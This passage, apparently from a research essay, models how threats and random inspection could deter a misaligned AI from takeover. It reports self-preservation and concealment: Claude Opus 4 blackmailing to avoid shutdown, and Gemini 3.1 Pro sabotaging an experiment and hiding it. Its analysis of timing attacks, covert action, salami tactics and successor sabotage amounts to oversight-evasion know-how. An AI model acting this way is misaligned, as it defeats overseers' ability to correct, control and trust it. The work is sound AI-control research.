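In the table, the threat of punishment never raises the overall chance of a takeover and sometimes lowers it. The AI waits for better odds before attacking, but this gives humans more time to shut it down first. Raising the shutdown risk from 5% to 20% also lowers the chance of a takeover, because this AI gains nothing from compliance and will attack sooner or later. Raising it further, to 30%, doesn't help, because the AI then attacks before the extra risk has had much time to stop it. With punishment, the chance of a takeover rises slightly, from 41% to 42%. If an AI were content to comply, however, false alarms could provoke an attack that would otherwise never have happened.

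These benefits come from stopping the AI by luck, before anyone knows what it is planning. They are worth less if humans then build another AI with the same faults. Humans would use the delay better by finding out whether the AI is misaligned and improving their defences against it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that human leverage over AI mainly gives humans time, which they should use to develop ways to verify alignment, enforce commitments and give AIs goals that limited resources can satisfy.

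Humans might not use the time that way. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells a story set in March 2028 about CoCo-Q, a misaligned AI that would like to seize power but knows it would probably fail. It mostly follows instructions but quietly sabotages some safety research when it can. Because there has been no major incident, company leaders and governments ignore calls to slow down. CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover, but in December the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

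The model assumes that the AI's chance of success rises, but it could fall if humans use the time well. If the AI expected better security to cut its chance from 50% to 45% in the next period, it would have no reason to wait. Even with a penalty of 0.5 for failure and only a 5% risk of shutdown, attacking now would be worth 0.25 and waiting 0.16. Some German generals reasoned like this before 1914, when they wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming. To get through such a period safely, humans would need a punishment that deterred the AI at its current strength (a penalty of at least 1 in this example), or they would have to improve their defences before the AI noticed.

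### AIs that attack too early

So far we have assumed that the AI knows its chances of success. A real AI would have to estimate them for a kind of conflict that has never happened, and the AIs that most overestimated their chances would tend to attack first.

Suppose 100 AIs each have a 30% chance of success, and each will attack if it thinks its chance is above 60%. Their estimates are right on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 12 percentage points. Any one AI has a 0.6% chance of being overconfident enough to attack, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 100 will. Among 1,000 such AIs, an attack is almost certain. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

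An attack like this would probably fail, and it would alert humans to the danger from the AIs that had judged their chances more accurately. But the threat of retaliation makes such an attack less likely. The 60% threshold comes from the first worked example, in which complying was worth 60, victory 100 and failure 0. If punishment made failure worth −33, the threshold would rise to 70%, and the chance that any of the 100 AIs would attack would fall to about 4%. Humans would be safer in the short run but would learn less about the danger.

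The argument for early attacks relies on many independent estimates. A thousand copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, so they might behave more like a single AI. With ten independent estimates, the chance of a premature attack is only 6%. Rapid progress would also weaken the argument, because a later and more capable AI might be ready before an overconfident early one had finished preparing.

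A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that reckless AIs would not be the dangerous ones. The commenter expected an AI to behave quite rationally by the time it had more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity. Another replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and its future self, because training might not have selected for that skill. Such an AI could also err by waiting too long. The reply is plausible because planning a cyberattack and deciding whether to trust one's future self require different skills. However, neither commenter had evidence from an AI that had faced the choice.

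A third objection was that AIs with little chance of winning have better options than an attack. They could trade with people, seek legal rights, or argue publicly for their goals, and their arguments might continue to influence people after the AIs were gone.

One early attack could also set off others. In the two-period model without punishment, a 5% risk of shutdown makes an AI wait and a 20% risk makes it attack. If a failed attack frightened humans into shutting down AIs indiscriminately, raising the risk from 5% to 20%, every other misaligned AI in the same position would have a reason to attack at once. Shutting down only the systems with clear evidence against them would be less likely to cause this.

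### Warnings that people explain away

A failed attack works as a warning only if people notice it and understand what it was. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that this may be difficult, although none was a takeover attempt.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) covers cases in which AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. It places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on the institute's scale of loss-of-control risk. The security executive Aviv Nahum took a calmer view in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), attributing that summer's incidents to "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion".

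The two views are compatible, since a model can do something dangerous because a person configured its test environment badly. But people could also blame an AI's failed attempt to seize power on a preventable mistake. Such incidents can be hard to find, too. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, then found in August that it had missed a fourth, from January.

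Persuading a sceptical government might require an attack that got a long way before it failed. An AI capable of such an attack would have had a real chance of winning, and could do great harm even in defeat. In the timing model, an "early" attack has a 50% chance of success, and nobody should want to take that risk for the sake of a warning. The warnings worth having come from much weaker systems, but those are the easiest to dismiss.

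### When a newer model is coming

Companies regularly replace their models, so an AI that waits for an opportunity may be replaced before one arises. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gives an example in which OpenAI's security is good enough to stop a future GPT-6 from ever escaping, but GPT-8, which follows two years later, will be able to escape. Good behaviour might protect GPT-6's goals from being changed in its own training, but this does little for those goals unless GPT-8 has similar ones.

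An AI's successors could share its goals if similar training methods tend to produce similar goals. Otherwise GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's training while humans monitored it, and in a way that also led GPT-7 to influence GPT-8. Bostrom points out that an AI confident of having a like-minded successor might not mind being shut down. It might even malfunction in a way that reassured the engineers, so that they would trust the next system more.

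Suppose, in the timing model, that humans will replace the AI after the current period and that its successor will have a 90% chance of taking over. If failure carries no penalty, the AI leaves the attack to its successor only if it thinks the successor is at least 56% likely to share its goals. If a failed attack by either AI carries a penalty of 0.5, 30% is enough. Punishment therefore encourages an AI to rely on its successors, as well as to wait until it is stronger itself.

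Redwood Research doubts that many AIs could count on a successor to achieve their goals. An AI that cares about its own survival or welfare gains nothing from a successor that merely resembles it, and two misaligned AIs may have quite different goals. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by deliberately varying the training data and other major elements between models. This would make it harder for one generation to help the next, but an AI without a like-minded successor has more reason to act before it is replaced. If failure left it no worse off than replacement, it would attack even with a 1% chance of success. If failure left it worse off by 0.5, half of what it would gain from success, it would need a chance above one in three. To raise the threshold that far, humans would have to make failure that much worse than the replacement it already expects.

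*Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that, replacement aside, further training could change the AI's goals while it waits, and that the AI would have to weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chance of success. In the timing model, a round of training that left the AI with goals only 80% as valuable by its present standards would have the same effect as a 20% risk of shutdown. The post also mentions events outside the AI's control, such as a rival model pulling ahead or a board firing its chief executive. Its guess is that these are less of a threat than training but harder to avoid, so they limit how long the AI can wait to become slightly more certain of success.

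Carlsmith adds that an AI may have less to gain if it waits. An AI at a second-tier company might survive until a general AI uprising and then have to compete with many other AIs for a share of power. And an AI that cares only about the next six months will not wait a year for a chance to escape.

An AI threatened with replacement could try to stay in use. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of risky behaviours, lists sabotaging a successor's deployment, making the successor look inferior, and copying the AI's own weights into the storage meant for the successor. These tactics are less risky than an open takeover attempt, and if they worked, the AI could wait longer without being replaced.

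Humans could also offer the AI a deal. Redwood Research proposes deals with AIs that have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable models to replace them. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and report security flaws it knew about. In return, humans would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests, holding most of it back until they could check whether the AI had kept its word. Even an AI that wanted as many resources as possible might accept, because it would have so little chance of gaining control by itself. It could instead secretly side with a later AI, but an AI that doesn't exist yet can't promise it anything, whereas humans can negotiate now.

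## Concealment and random inspection

An AI that expects punishment could also act at once and hope that nobody notices. Humans can punish only what they detect, so if they detect little, a more frightening threat may only change how the AI misbehaves.

### Open or covert action

Suppose an AI can take resources from humans openly or covertly. Open action gains it 100, and humans always detect it. Covert action gains it 60, and humans detect it 20% of the time. Punishment costs the AI 150, but the AI keeps its gains even then, perhaps because it has already spent them on its goals. Obeying is worth 0. (These figures are illustrative.)

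If humans retaliate with probability r against any action they detect, open action is worth 100 − 150r to the AI. Covert action is worth 60 − 0.2 × 150r, or 60 − 30r.

| Chance of retaliation | Value of open action | Value of covert action | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | Acts openly |
| 25% | 62.5 | 52.5 | Acts openly |
| 50% | 25 | 45 | Acts covertly |
| 100% | −50 | 30 | Acts covertly |

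The AI switches to covert action once the chance of retaliation passes one-third. The threat does reduce how much the AI takes, from 100 to 60. But covert action is still worth 30 to the AI even if retaliation is certain, so it never obeys.

At a 25% chance of retaliation, humans would see every theft, but at 50% they would see only one in five. Recorded incidents would fall by 80% even though the AI was stealing as often as before, and humans could mistake that drop for successful deterrence.

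If retaliation is certain, humans have to detect 40% of covert acts to deter them, because 0.4 × 150 = 60. If they retaliate only half the time, they have to detect 80%. If they retaliate less than 40% of the time, even perfect detection is not enough. Schelling left punishment to chance to make the threat more believable, but this also makes hidden acts harder to deter.

### Marginal deterrence

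Marginal deterrence is economists' term for the way extra expected punishment for a worse act discourages an offender from choosing it over a lesser one. George Stigler pointed out in his 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Likewise, if a minor assault were punished by execution, an attacker would face no extra punishment for murder.

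If humans deleted an AI for any breach, an AI that had already committed a minor one could face no extra punishment for a larger one. Suppose an AI has committed a minor breach, and an investigation has a 50% chance of uncovering everything it has done. It could now commit a larger breach that gains it 60. If humans would delete it for either breach, and deletion is a loss of 150 to the AI, its expected punishment is 75 whether or not it commits the larger breach, so it does. If the penalty for the minor breach were only 10, committing the larger one would raise its expected punishment from 5 to 75. That increase of 70 is more than the 60 it would gain, so the AI would not commit the larger breach.

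*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), a later formal analysis, supports some leniency. Mookherjee and Png modeled an activity that people can engage in to different degrees, with the authorities monitoring every level at the same rate. They found that expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

The choice between open and covert action has a similar margin. If retaliation is certain, a penalty of just over 100 deters the open theft, but deterring the covert theft takes a penalty of more than 300 at a 20% detection rate. Humans could therefore punish concealment more severely than open disobedience, or punish an AI less if it reports its own breaches. But if the largest penalty they can impose is 150, they can't punish concealment enough to deter it at that detection rate, and have to detect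 more of it.

Mistaken punishment makes deterrence harder. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap between the punishment the guilty and the innocent can expect. If an obedient AI in the example faced a 10% chance of punishment, the chance of punishment after a covert act would have to be 50% instead of 40%. Jumpy overseers were dangerous in the extended version of Saklakov's model for the same reason, since the AI faced a risk of punishment however it behaved.

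Stigler's essay also suggests a partial answer to salami tactics. If each offence has an independent probability p of being detected, the probability of detecting at least one of n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An AI that divided a takeover into twenty covert steps, each with an independent 5% chance of detection, would have a 64% chance of being detected at least once. Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to attempt large crimes, but very rarely, and that both the penalty and the chance of detection should therefore rise with the seriousness of the offence. For an AI, that would mean most closely monitoring the few systems and permissions that could make a single hidden act decisive.

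### Certainty and severity

In the open-or-covert example, doubling the penalty to 300 would have the same effect as doubling the detection rate to 40%. Evidence about human crime suggests that raising the detection rate works better, though severe penalties seem to take less effort because humans don't have to carry them out often. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

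Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension, because it is unclear from the evidence whether a higher chance of prison after arrest deters anyone. Longer sentences have had small effects or none. In California, people with two "strikes" faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, and police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with one strike. Tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not clearly fall when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts.

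Changes in policing have had larger effects. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, rose less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall rose by roughly 50% during terror alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

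The punishment still has to be unpleasant. In one experiment, the threat of a short but imminent stay in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from offending, and finds little evidence that better investigations deter anyone. For AI, the closest equivalent to a sentinel is monitoring that can interrupt an action, which is as much denial as punishment.

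An AI might not be as indifferent to the severity of punishment as humans are. Nagin suggests that certainty matters partly because an arrest brings disapproval from friends and family and a loss of standing, whatever the sentence. People may also give little weight to the twentieth year of a sentence because it is so far away. Neither reason would apply to a patient AI with no social standing to lose. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that offenders who respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size are risk-seeking. A risk-averse AI of the kind that Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train would respond more to severity.

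Humans have better reasons to rely on detection. Punishment can only get so severe, since an AI can be deleted only once, and threats of the worst punishments are hard to believe if carrying them out would also hurt humans. Mistakes do more damage when penalties are severe. Detection also gives humans a chance to stop the act and undo it, which a severe penalty doesn't give them if the act goes undetected.

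### How often to inspect

Humans can't check everything a capable AI does, so they have to choose what to inspect. Suppose now that when they catch the AI cheating, they take back what it gained as well as punishing it. Cheating gains the AI g if nobody inspects and costs it b if somebody does. Obeying is worth 0. If humans inspect with probability q and inspections always reveal cheating, cheating is worth

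(1 − q)g − qb

Cheating stops paying when this reaches zero, which happens at an inspection rate of

q = g / (g + b)

If cheating gains 60 and the penalty is 150, the threshold inspection rate is 60/210, or about 29%. At a 20% inspection rate, cheating is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 150 = 18. At 30% it is worth −3, and the AI obeys. The threshold is lower than the 40% in the first example because the AI now also loses its gains when humans catch it.

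If each inspection has a 50% chance of revealing the cheating, humans have to inspect about 57% of the time to deter the AI. If that chance is below 29%, even inspecting every time won't deter it.

Randomizing inspections helps deter an AI that judges options by their average value, because the AI can choose when to cheat, while randomizing the punishment adds nothing. If humans inspected three occasions in ten on a fixed schedule, the AI would obey on those three and cheat on the other seven, gaining 60 each time. If a random draw picked the occasions, three inspections would deter cheating on all ten.

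Humans can publish the inspection rate and the penalty. They only need to keep the result of each random draw secret. A device should make the draw, because people are bad at choosing randomly on their own.

How humans randomize inspections also matters. Suppose they choose exactly three of the next ten days at random, and the AI knows when each inspection has taken place. There is a 70% chance that all three inspections will be over before the tenth day, and the AI can then safely cheat on that day. A separate random draw each morning, with a 30% chance of inspection, avoids this problem because past inspections reveal nothing about future ones. However, humans will sometimes have to carry out more than three inspections.

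Random inspection also largely avoids the assurance dilemma, because an obedient AI loses almost nothing by being inspected. This holds only if inspectors rarely mistake innocent behaviour for cheating and the AI is punished only for what they find.

### Why inspectors need to commit themselves

Inspections cost money, and an inspector who never finds anything will be tempted to stop. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they wanted to know how to verify arms control agreements.

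Suppose humans lose 5 by inspecting, 100 from cheating they miss, and nothing more from cheating they detect. If they expected the AI to obey, they wouldn't inspect, and the AI would then cheat. If they expected it to cheat, they would always inspect, and it would then obey. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. Humans inspect 29% of the time, which leaves the AI indifferent between cheating and obeying. The AI cheats 5% of the time, which leaves humans indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because they lose 5 by inspecting and an average of 5 (5% of 100) by not inspecting.

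In this game, a harsher penalty lowers the inspection rate but doesn't change how often the AI cheats. If the penalty rises from 150 to 540, the inspection rate falls to 10% and the AI still cheats 5% of the time, because its rate of cheating depends on the humans' costs. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result in 1989 to argue that raising penalties may not reduce crime. His argument assumes that inspectors cut back as soon as they think offenders are behaving, but real police forces may do so slowly or not at all.

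Humans do better if they announce a random inspection rate and commit to it, as the game theorist Michael Maschler showed for inspectors in the 1960s. In this example, a binding 30% rate makes the AI obey and reduces humans' average loss per occasion from 5 to 1.5. The difficulty is to keep inspecting after years of finding nothing.

### Evidence from audits and checkpoints

Tax audits provide the clearest test of a known chance of inspection. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

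Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had more effect when they gave a higher chance of an audit. The experiment therefore supports raising the probability of inspection. A certain audit worked better than a random one, so the experiment does not show that people fear random audits more.

The larger difference in the Danish study depended on who reported the income. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authorities, but people evaded tax on more than a third of the income they reported themselves. This had little to do with fear, since most Danes could hardly cheat on their wages when the tax office already had the figures. For an AI, the equivalent would be a reliable record of its actions from a source other than the AI itself.

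In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) worked with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan to test unpredictable checkpoint locations in a campaign against drunk driving. Some stations always set up their checkpoints at the best spot, on the same day of the week. Others moved them among the three best spots on random days. Of 183 police stations, 123 ran checkpoints and the rest served as a comparison group, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

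Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers quickly learned where the police were, and some took other roads. The rotating checkpoints also covered three roads instead of one, so wider coverage may explain part of the benefit. Similarly, if an AI had several ways to misbehave, inspecting only the most likely one would push it towards the others.

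*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) randomly varied inspections of vendors who were selling fish illegally in Chile, and used mystery shoppers to see what the vendors did. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. They also worked less well when they were very frequent, because vendors learned faster how to avoid fines.

The second finding is a concern for AI oversight because an AI may learn faster than the fish vendors did. The formula for the inspection rate assumes that the hundredth inspection is as likely to reveal cheating as the first. If the AI learns something about how inspectors work from each inspection, inspecting more often could eventually reduce the chance of detection. Inspectors would then have to vary their methods as well as their timing.

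*On Deterrence*, by Schubert and Mulvey, describes research on serious young offenders, who raised their estimate of the risk of being caught by about 5% on average after an arrest and lowered it when they got away with a crime. An AI that got away with several small breaches might similarly, and perhaps correctly, conclude that humans inspect less than they claim.

In the 2019 version of *Slippery Fish*, an information campaign aimed at consumers was two-thirds as effective as the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign. A campaign that reduces demand lowers g, the gain from cheating. Humans could lower g for an AI by limiting what it can reach. If cheating gained it 20 instead of 60, an inspection rate of 12% would be enough.

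### When people don't know the odds

None of those studies isolates the effect of not knowing the odds themselves. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman suggested in 1990 that police, who were too few to make punishment certain, could turn up unpredictably and leave offenders unsure of the risk without lowering it on average.

Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011), in *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, tested the idea with hypothetical choices put to college students and with data from a long-running study of serious adolescent offenders. Vague odds of detection deterred some crimes more than clear odds with the same average, but only when people thought detection was unlikely. When they thought it was likely, vagueness made offending more attractive.

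A driver who will speed only if the chance of a ticket is below 30% shows why. If her best guess is 10% but she is very unsure of it, the true chance might be above 30%, so her doubt is a reason to slow down. If her best guess is 80%, doubt gives her some hope that the true chance is below 30%.

In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, Barnum and Nagin (2021) measured this doubt directly. They showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car travelling at 76, 82 or 86 miles per hour where the limit was 70. The drivers estimated their chance of getting a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and said how likely they would be to drive that fast themselves.

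Among drivers who put the risk at 18% or less, each step towards "very unsure" lowered the stated chance of speeding by 3.4 percentage points. Above 18%, the drop was about 0.9 points. These estimates suggest that the effect mostly disappears at higher risks, although Barnum and Nagin describe it as reversing. They also found that doubt had at most half as much influence as the perceived risk, and they cite an earlier study in which doubt had no significant effect.

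These are answers to survey questions about speeding, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would behave. An AI that maximises expected value would ignore the vagueness and act on its best estimate of the odds. If an AI responded to vague odds as people do, hiding the odds would help only while humans inspected rarely. Once humans could detect most misbehaviour, they would do better to tell the AI so.

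### Arvan's argument for deterrence over testing

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks humans will have to rely on deterrence because testing can't work. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that people can put a language model into an effectively unlimited number of situations, but researchers can test only a tiny share of them. No test has covered the most important situation, in which an AI really has power over humanity.

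Arvan compares two rules that an AI might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power at a certain moment, then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules fit everything that researchers could observe before that moment. Arvan concludes that adequate behaviour in AI can come only from the methods that work on people, namely "police, military and social practices" that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and reform offenders.

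The first half of the argument is correct but proves less than Arvan claims. No finite set of observations, whether of an AI, a bridge or a person, excludes every alternative. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. If that date is in the future, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after it to be blue. Evidence can make one rule much more probable than another without excluding the other.

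A test helps only if an AI with hidden goals would sometimes fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has such goals, and that it would pass a test half the time if it had them and always if it didn't. One pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and five independent passes lower it to about 0.3%. But if an AI with hidden goals would always pass, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the AI takes. Arvan's worry is therefore strongest for an AI that can recognise tests, and current models often suspect that researchers are testing them.

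The second half of the argument has a more serious problem, because the same reasoning applies to deterrence. "Obey the police" and "obey the police until I can defeat them" also fit the same observations. If good behaviour in tests is no evidence of how an AI would act with real power, neither is good behaviour under threat. Humans also need to know something about the AI's goals to choose a punishment.

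A defender of Arvan could reply that deterrence needs much less of this knowledge. Inspectors need only a rough idea of how much an AI would gain by stealing computing power, how much the penalty would hurt it, and how often they would catch it. They don't need to know why it would steal. This is an advantage, but even a penalty such as the loss of computing power relies on a general assumption about what AIs want, and Arvan's argument gives no way to confirm that assumption.

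A random inspection of an AI's ordinary work is both a deterrent and a test, and the AI can't recognise the test as artificial because the work is real. Such inspections would reveal far more about an AI than laboratory tests alone, although they would not show how it would act if it had power over humanity.

Human institutions also function without preventing every crime. Stigler's essay starts from the view that complete enforcement would cost too much, so a society aims for the degree of compliance it thinks it can afford. That is reasonable for theft, because the police can keep enforcing the law after they miss one, but an AI that has taken control does not face another inspection. Under the formula, if the AI's gain from a takeover were 100 times its loss from the penalty, humans would have to catch the attempt 99% of the time, and early enough to stop it.

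## How current AI systems respond to threats

The AIs in the calculations so far were hypothetical and had clear goals. Researchers can put real language models under threat, though only in games, simulations and training. None of the experiments below gave a model a real chance to seize power, so they can test only parts of the argument, such as whether a model responds to a stated penalty and what it does when good behaviour won't protect it.

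### Penalties in the prompt

In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested some users' belief that language models work harder when threatened. They found that threats and offers of money made no consistent difference to accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions. The threats were of punishment for wrong answers, which a model can't avoid just by deciding to comply. The result is therefore weak evidence about deterrence, which concerns actions the model can choose whether to take.

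*Law in Silico* (2025) used language models to simulate people who could commit crimes, and varied what the prompt said about punishment. Crime rose sharply when the prompt said that people "rarely get in trouble for it", and fell to zero in all three scenarios when it said that serious consequences were likely. The simulated people could avoid this punishment by obeying the law. But a model could produce the same pattern just by imitating people's fear of prison. The wording also changed the likelihood and severity of punishment together, so the result can't show which mattered.

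*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models playing a card game became more cautious as the cost of entering each hand rose. They could avoid much of this cost by folding. Some cut back on both playing and raising, while others kept playing but raised less often. A penalty large enough to restrain one model might therefore have little effect on another.

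Punishing AI agents has worked less well so far than threatening to punish them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. However, all the agents ran on Grok models, and one agent that had been prompted to offend committed most of the crimes.

A threat also indicates what the user doesn't want, which could change a model's behaviour even if the penalty itself has no effect. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, with no penalty attached, could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence, replacing an instruction to beat the best chess programs with one to show ability against other players.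 An experiment on threats therefore needs a comparison prompt that forbids the same behaviour without a threat.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's tournament, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested threats between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

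Threats rarely produced restraint. The models took 268 actions at the nuclear level, which starts with alerts and demonstrations, and their opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. When the action involved using nuclear weapons or something more extreme, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

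Models could attach conditions to their threats, and the other side could reduce the danger by backing down. But the rules penalized backing down. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again. The models' aggression was therefore partly a sensible response to the game. The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions.

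GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, but it won six of the eight games with deadlines. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument that an AI about to be replaced has less reason to hold back. The results also make a model's restraint in one setting weak evidence of how it would behave when running out of time.

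Gemini came closest to testing the madman theory because it treated its reputation for unpredictability as an asset. It did what it had announced only half the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for Claude and GPT-5.2. Opponents judged its signals not credible 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT-5.2. Gemini won four of its 12 games against other models, the fewest of the three.

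This is only weak evidence against the theory. Twelve games is a very small sample, and Gemini differed from its rivals in other ways. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model in that role was partly acting as instructed.

The game also contained something like Schelling's randomised threat. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games. In two games, an accident turned a drastic but limited choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

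In Schelling's theory, a shared risk like this should make both sides more careful. Some models instead looked for ways to use their accidents. After one such accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably. Accidents were possible throughout the tournament, so the results can't show whether the models would have been more reckless without them.

Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn four and ended on turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne explains the difference by what opponents believed each model would do. They believed GPT-5.2 would show restraint, which did it no harm when it played itself but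 invited aggression from the other models.

Losing a simulated war has no consequences for a model outside the game, and much of its reasoning probably comes from Cold War texts about how leaders behave. The tournament is better evidence that models can understand and use threats than it is of how a model would respond to a real threat against itself.

### Threats that good behaviour can't avert

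In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* threatened models with something closer to a real loss. It placed them in fictional companies, where some learned that they were about to be replaced or shut down. In the best-known scenario, the model also learned from company emails that the person responsible for this was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

This threat was unconditional. In the version that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes from, the company's leaders had already approved the shutdown, and the model could not save itself by behaving well. In one response, the model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to serve its goal, so "I need to take action to prevent this". The theory predicts that an AI would behave this way if complying would leave it no better off than resisting and failing.

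Anthropic deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and notes that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. The results therefore do not show that threats always provoke models. A better test of deterrence would compare this scenario with one in which the fictional company promised to cancel the shutdown if the model behaved, and had kept similar promises before. If models resorted to blackmail less often in the second scenario, the promise would explain the difference.

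Newer experiments have used different scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model working as a research agent objects to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader overrules it and restricts where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it reasoned that the team would notice open resistance and restart the work. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they almost always told the team.

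Nobody had threatened to punish Gemini, so this was not a failure of deterrence, but it resembles the earlier example in which an AI switched to covert action once open action no longer benefited it. Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one using particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

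All these results are harder to interpret because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. A model that thinks a threat is fictional might ignore it, act out the story, or behave well because it thinks researchers are watching. In the research scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced this suspicion in 12 of 20 runs. But suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. In *CheatBench*, agents that said the task might be testing their honesty cheated no less than the others.

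### Caution when more is at stake

An AI attempting a takeover would be risking far more than it could in any experiment, but researchers can test whether models become more cautious as hypothetical stakes rise.

Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a guaranteed amount of money and a coin flip that paid either half or one and a half times its average payout. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average for certainty when it was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

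This increase is much too small for the bargain that Forethought proposes. At the highest stakes, the coin flip pays either $5 million or $15 million, and Opus 5 would need about $8.5 million to give it up. The AI in the $394 example would accept $5,000,069, because it is sure of $5 million either way and an even chance of another $10 million is worth only $69 to it. A model that is merely cautious about large sums could still place a high value on an even chance of controlling the world.

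In another version, the winnings supposedly determined how many extra processors the model or another AI would receive, how strongly developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person would get. Eight of nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution. GPT-5.6 responded to none of the consequences. Randomness alone would do little to deter a model that, like GPT-5.6 here, treated its own resources as numbers to average.

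In both versions, the model can avoid any loss by taking the certain amount. But the loss comes from bad luck, not from someone punishing the model for its choice. People often react differently to hostile acts than to accidents, and models trained on human writing might do the same.

The training experiments described earlier made Qwen3-8B more cautious, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But even with the best methods, Qwen3-8B chose the option that stood for rebellion about a third of the time when the stakes were astronomical. An AI might also have more than one opportunity to rebel. If it had a 70% chance of cooperating at each of five independent opportunities, it would cooperate at all five only 17% of the time.

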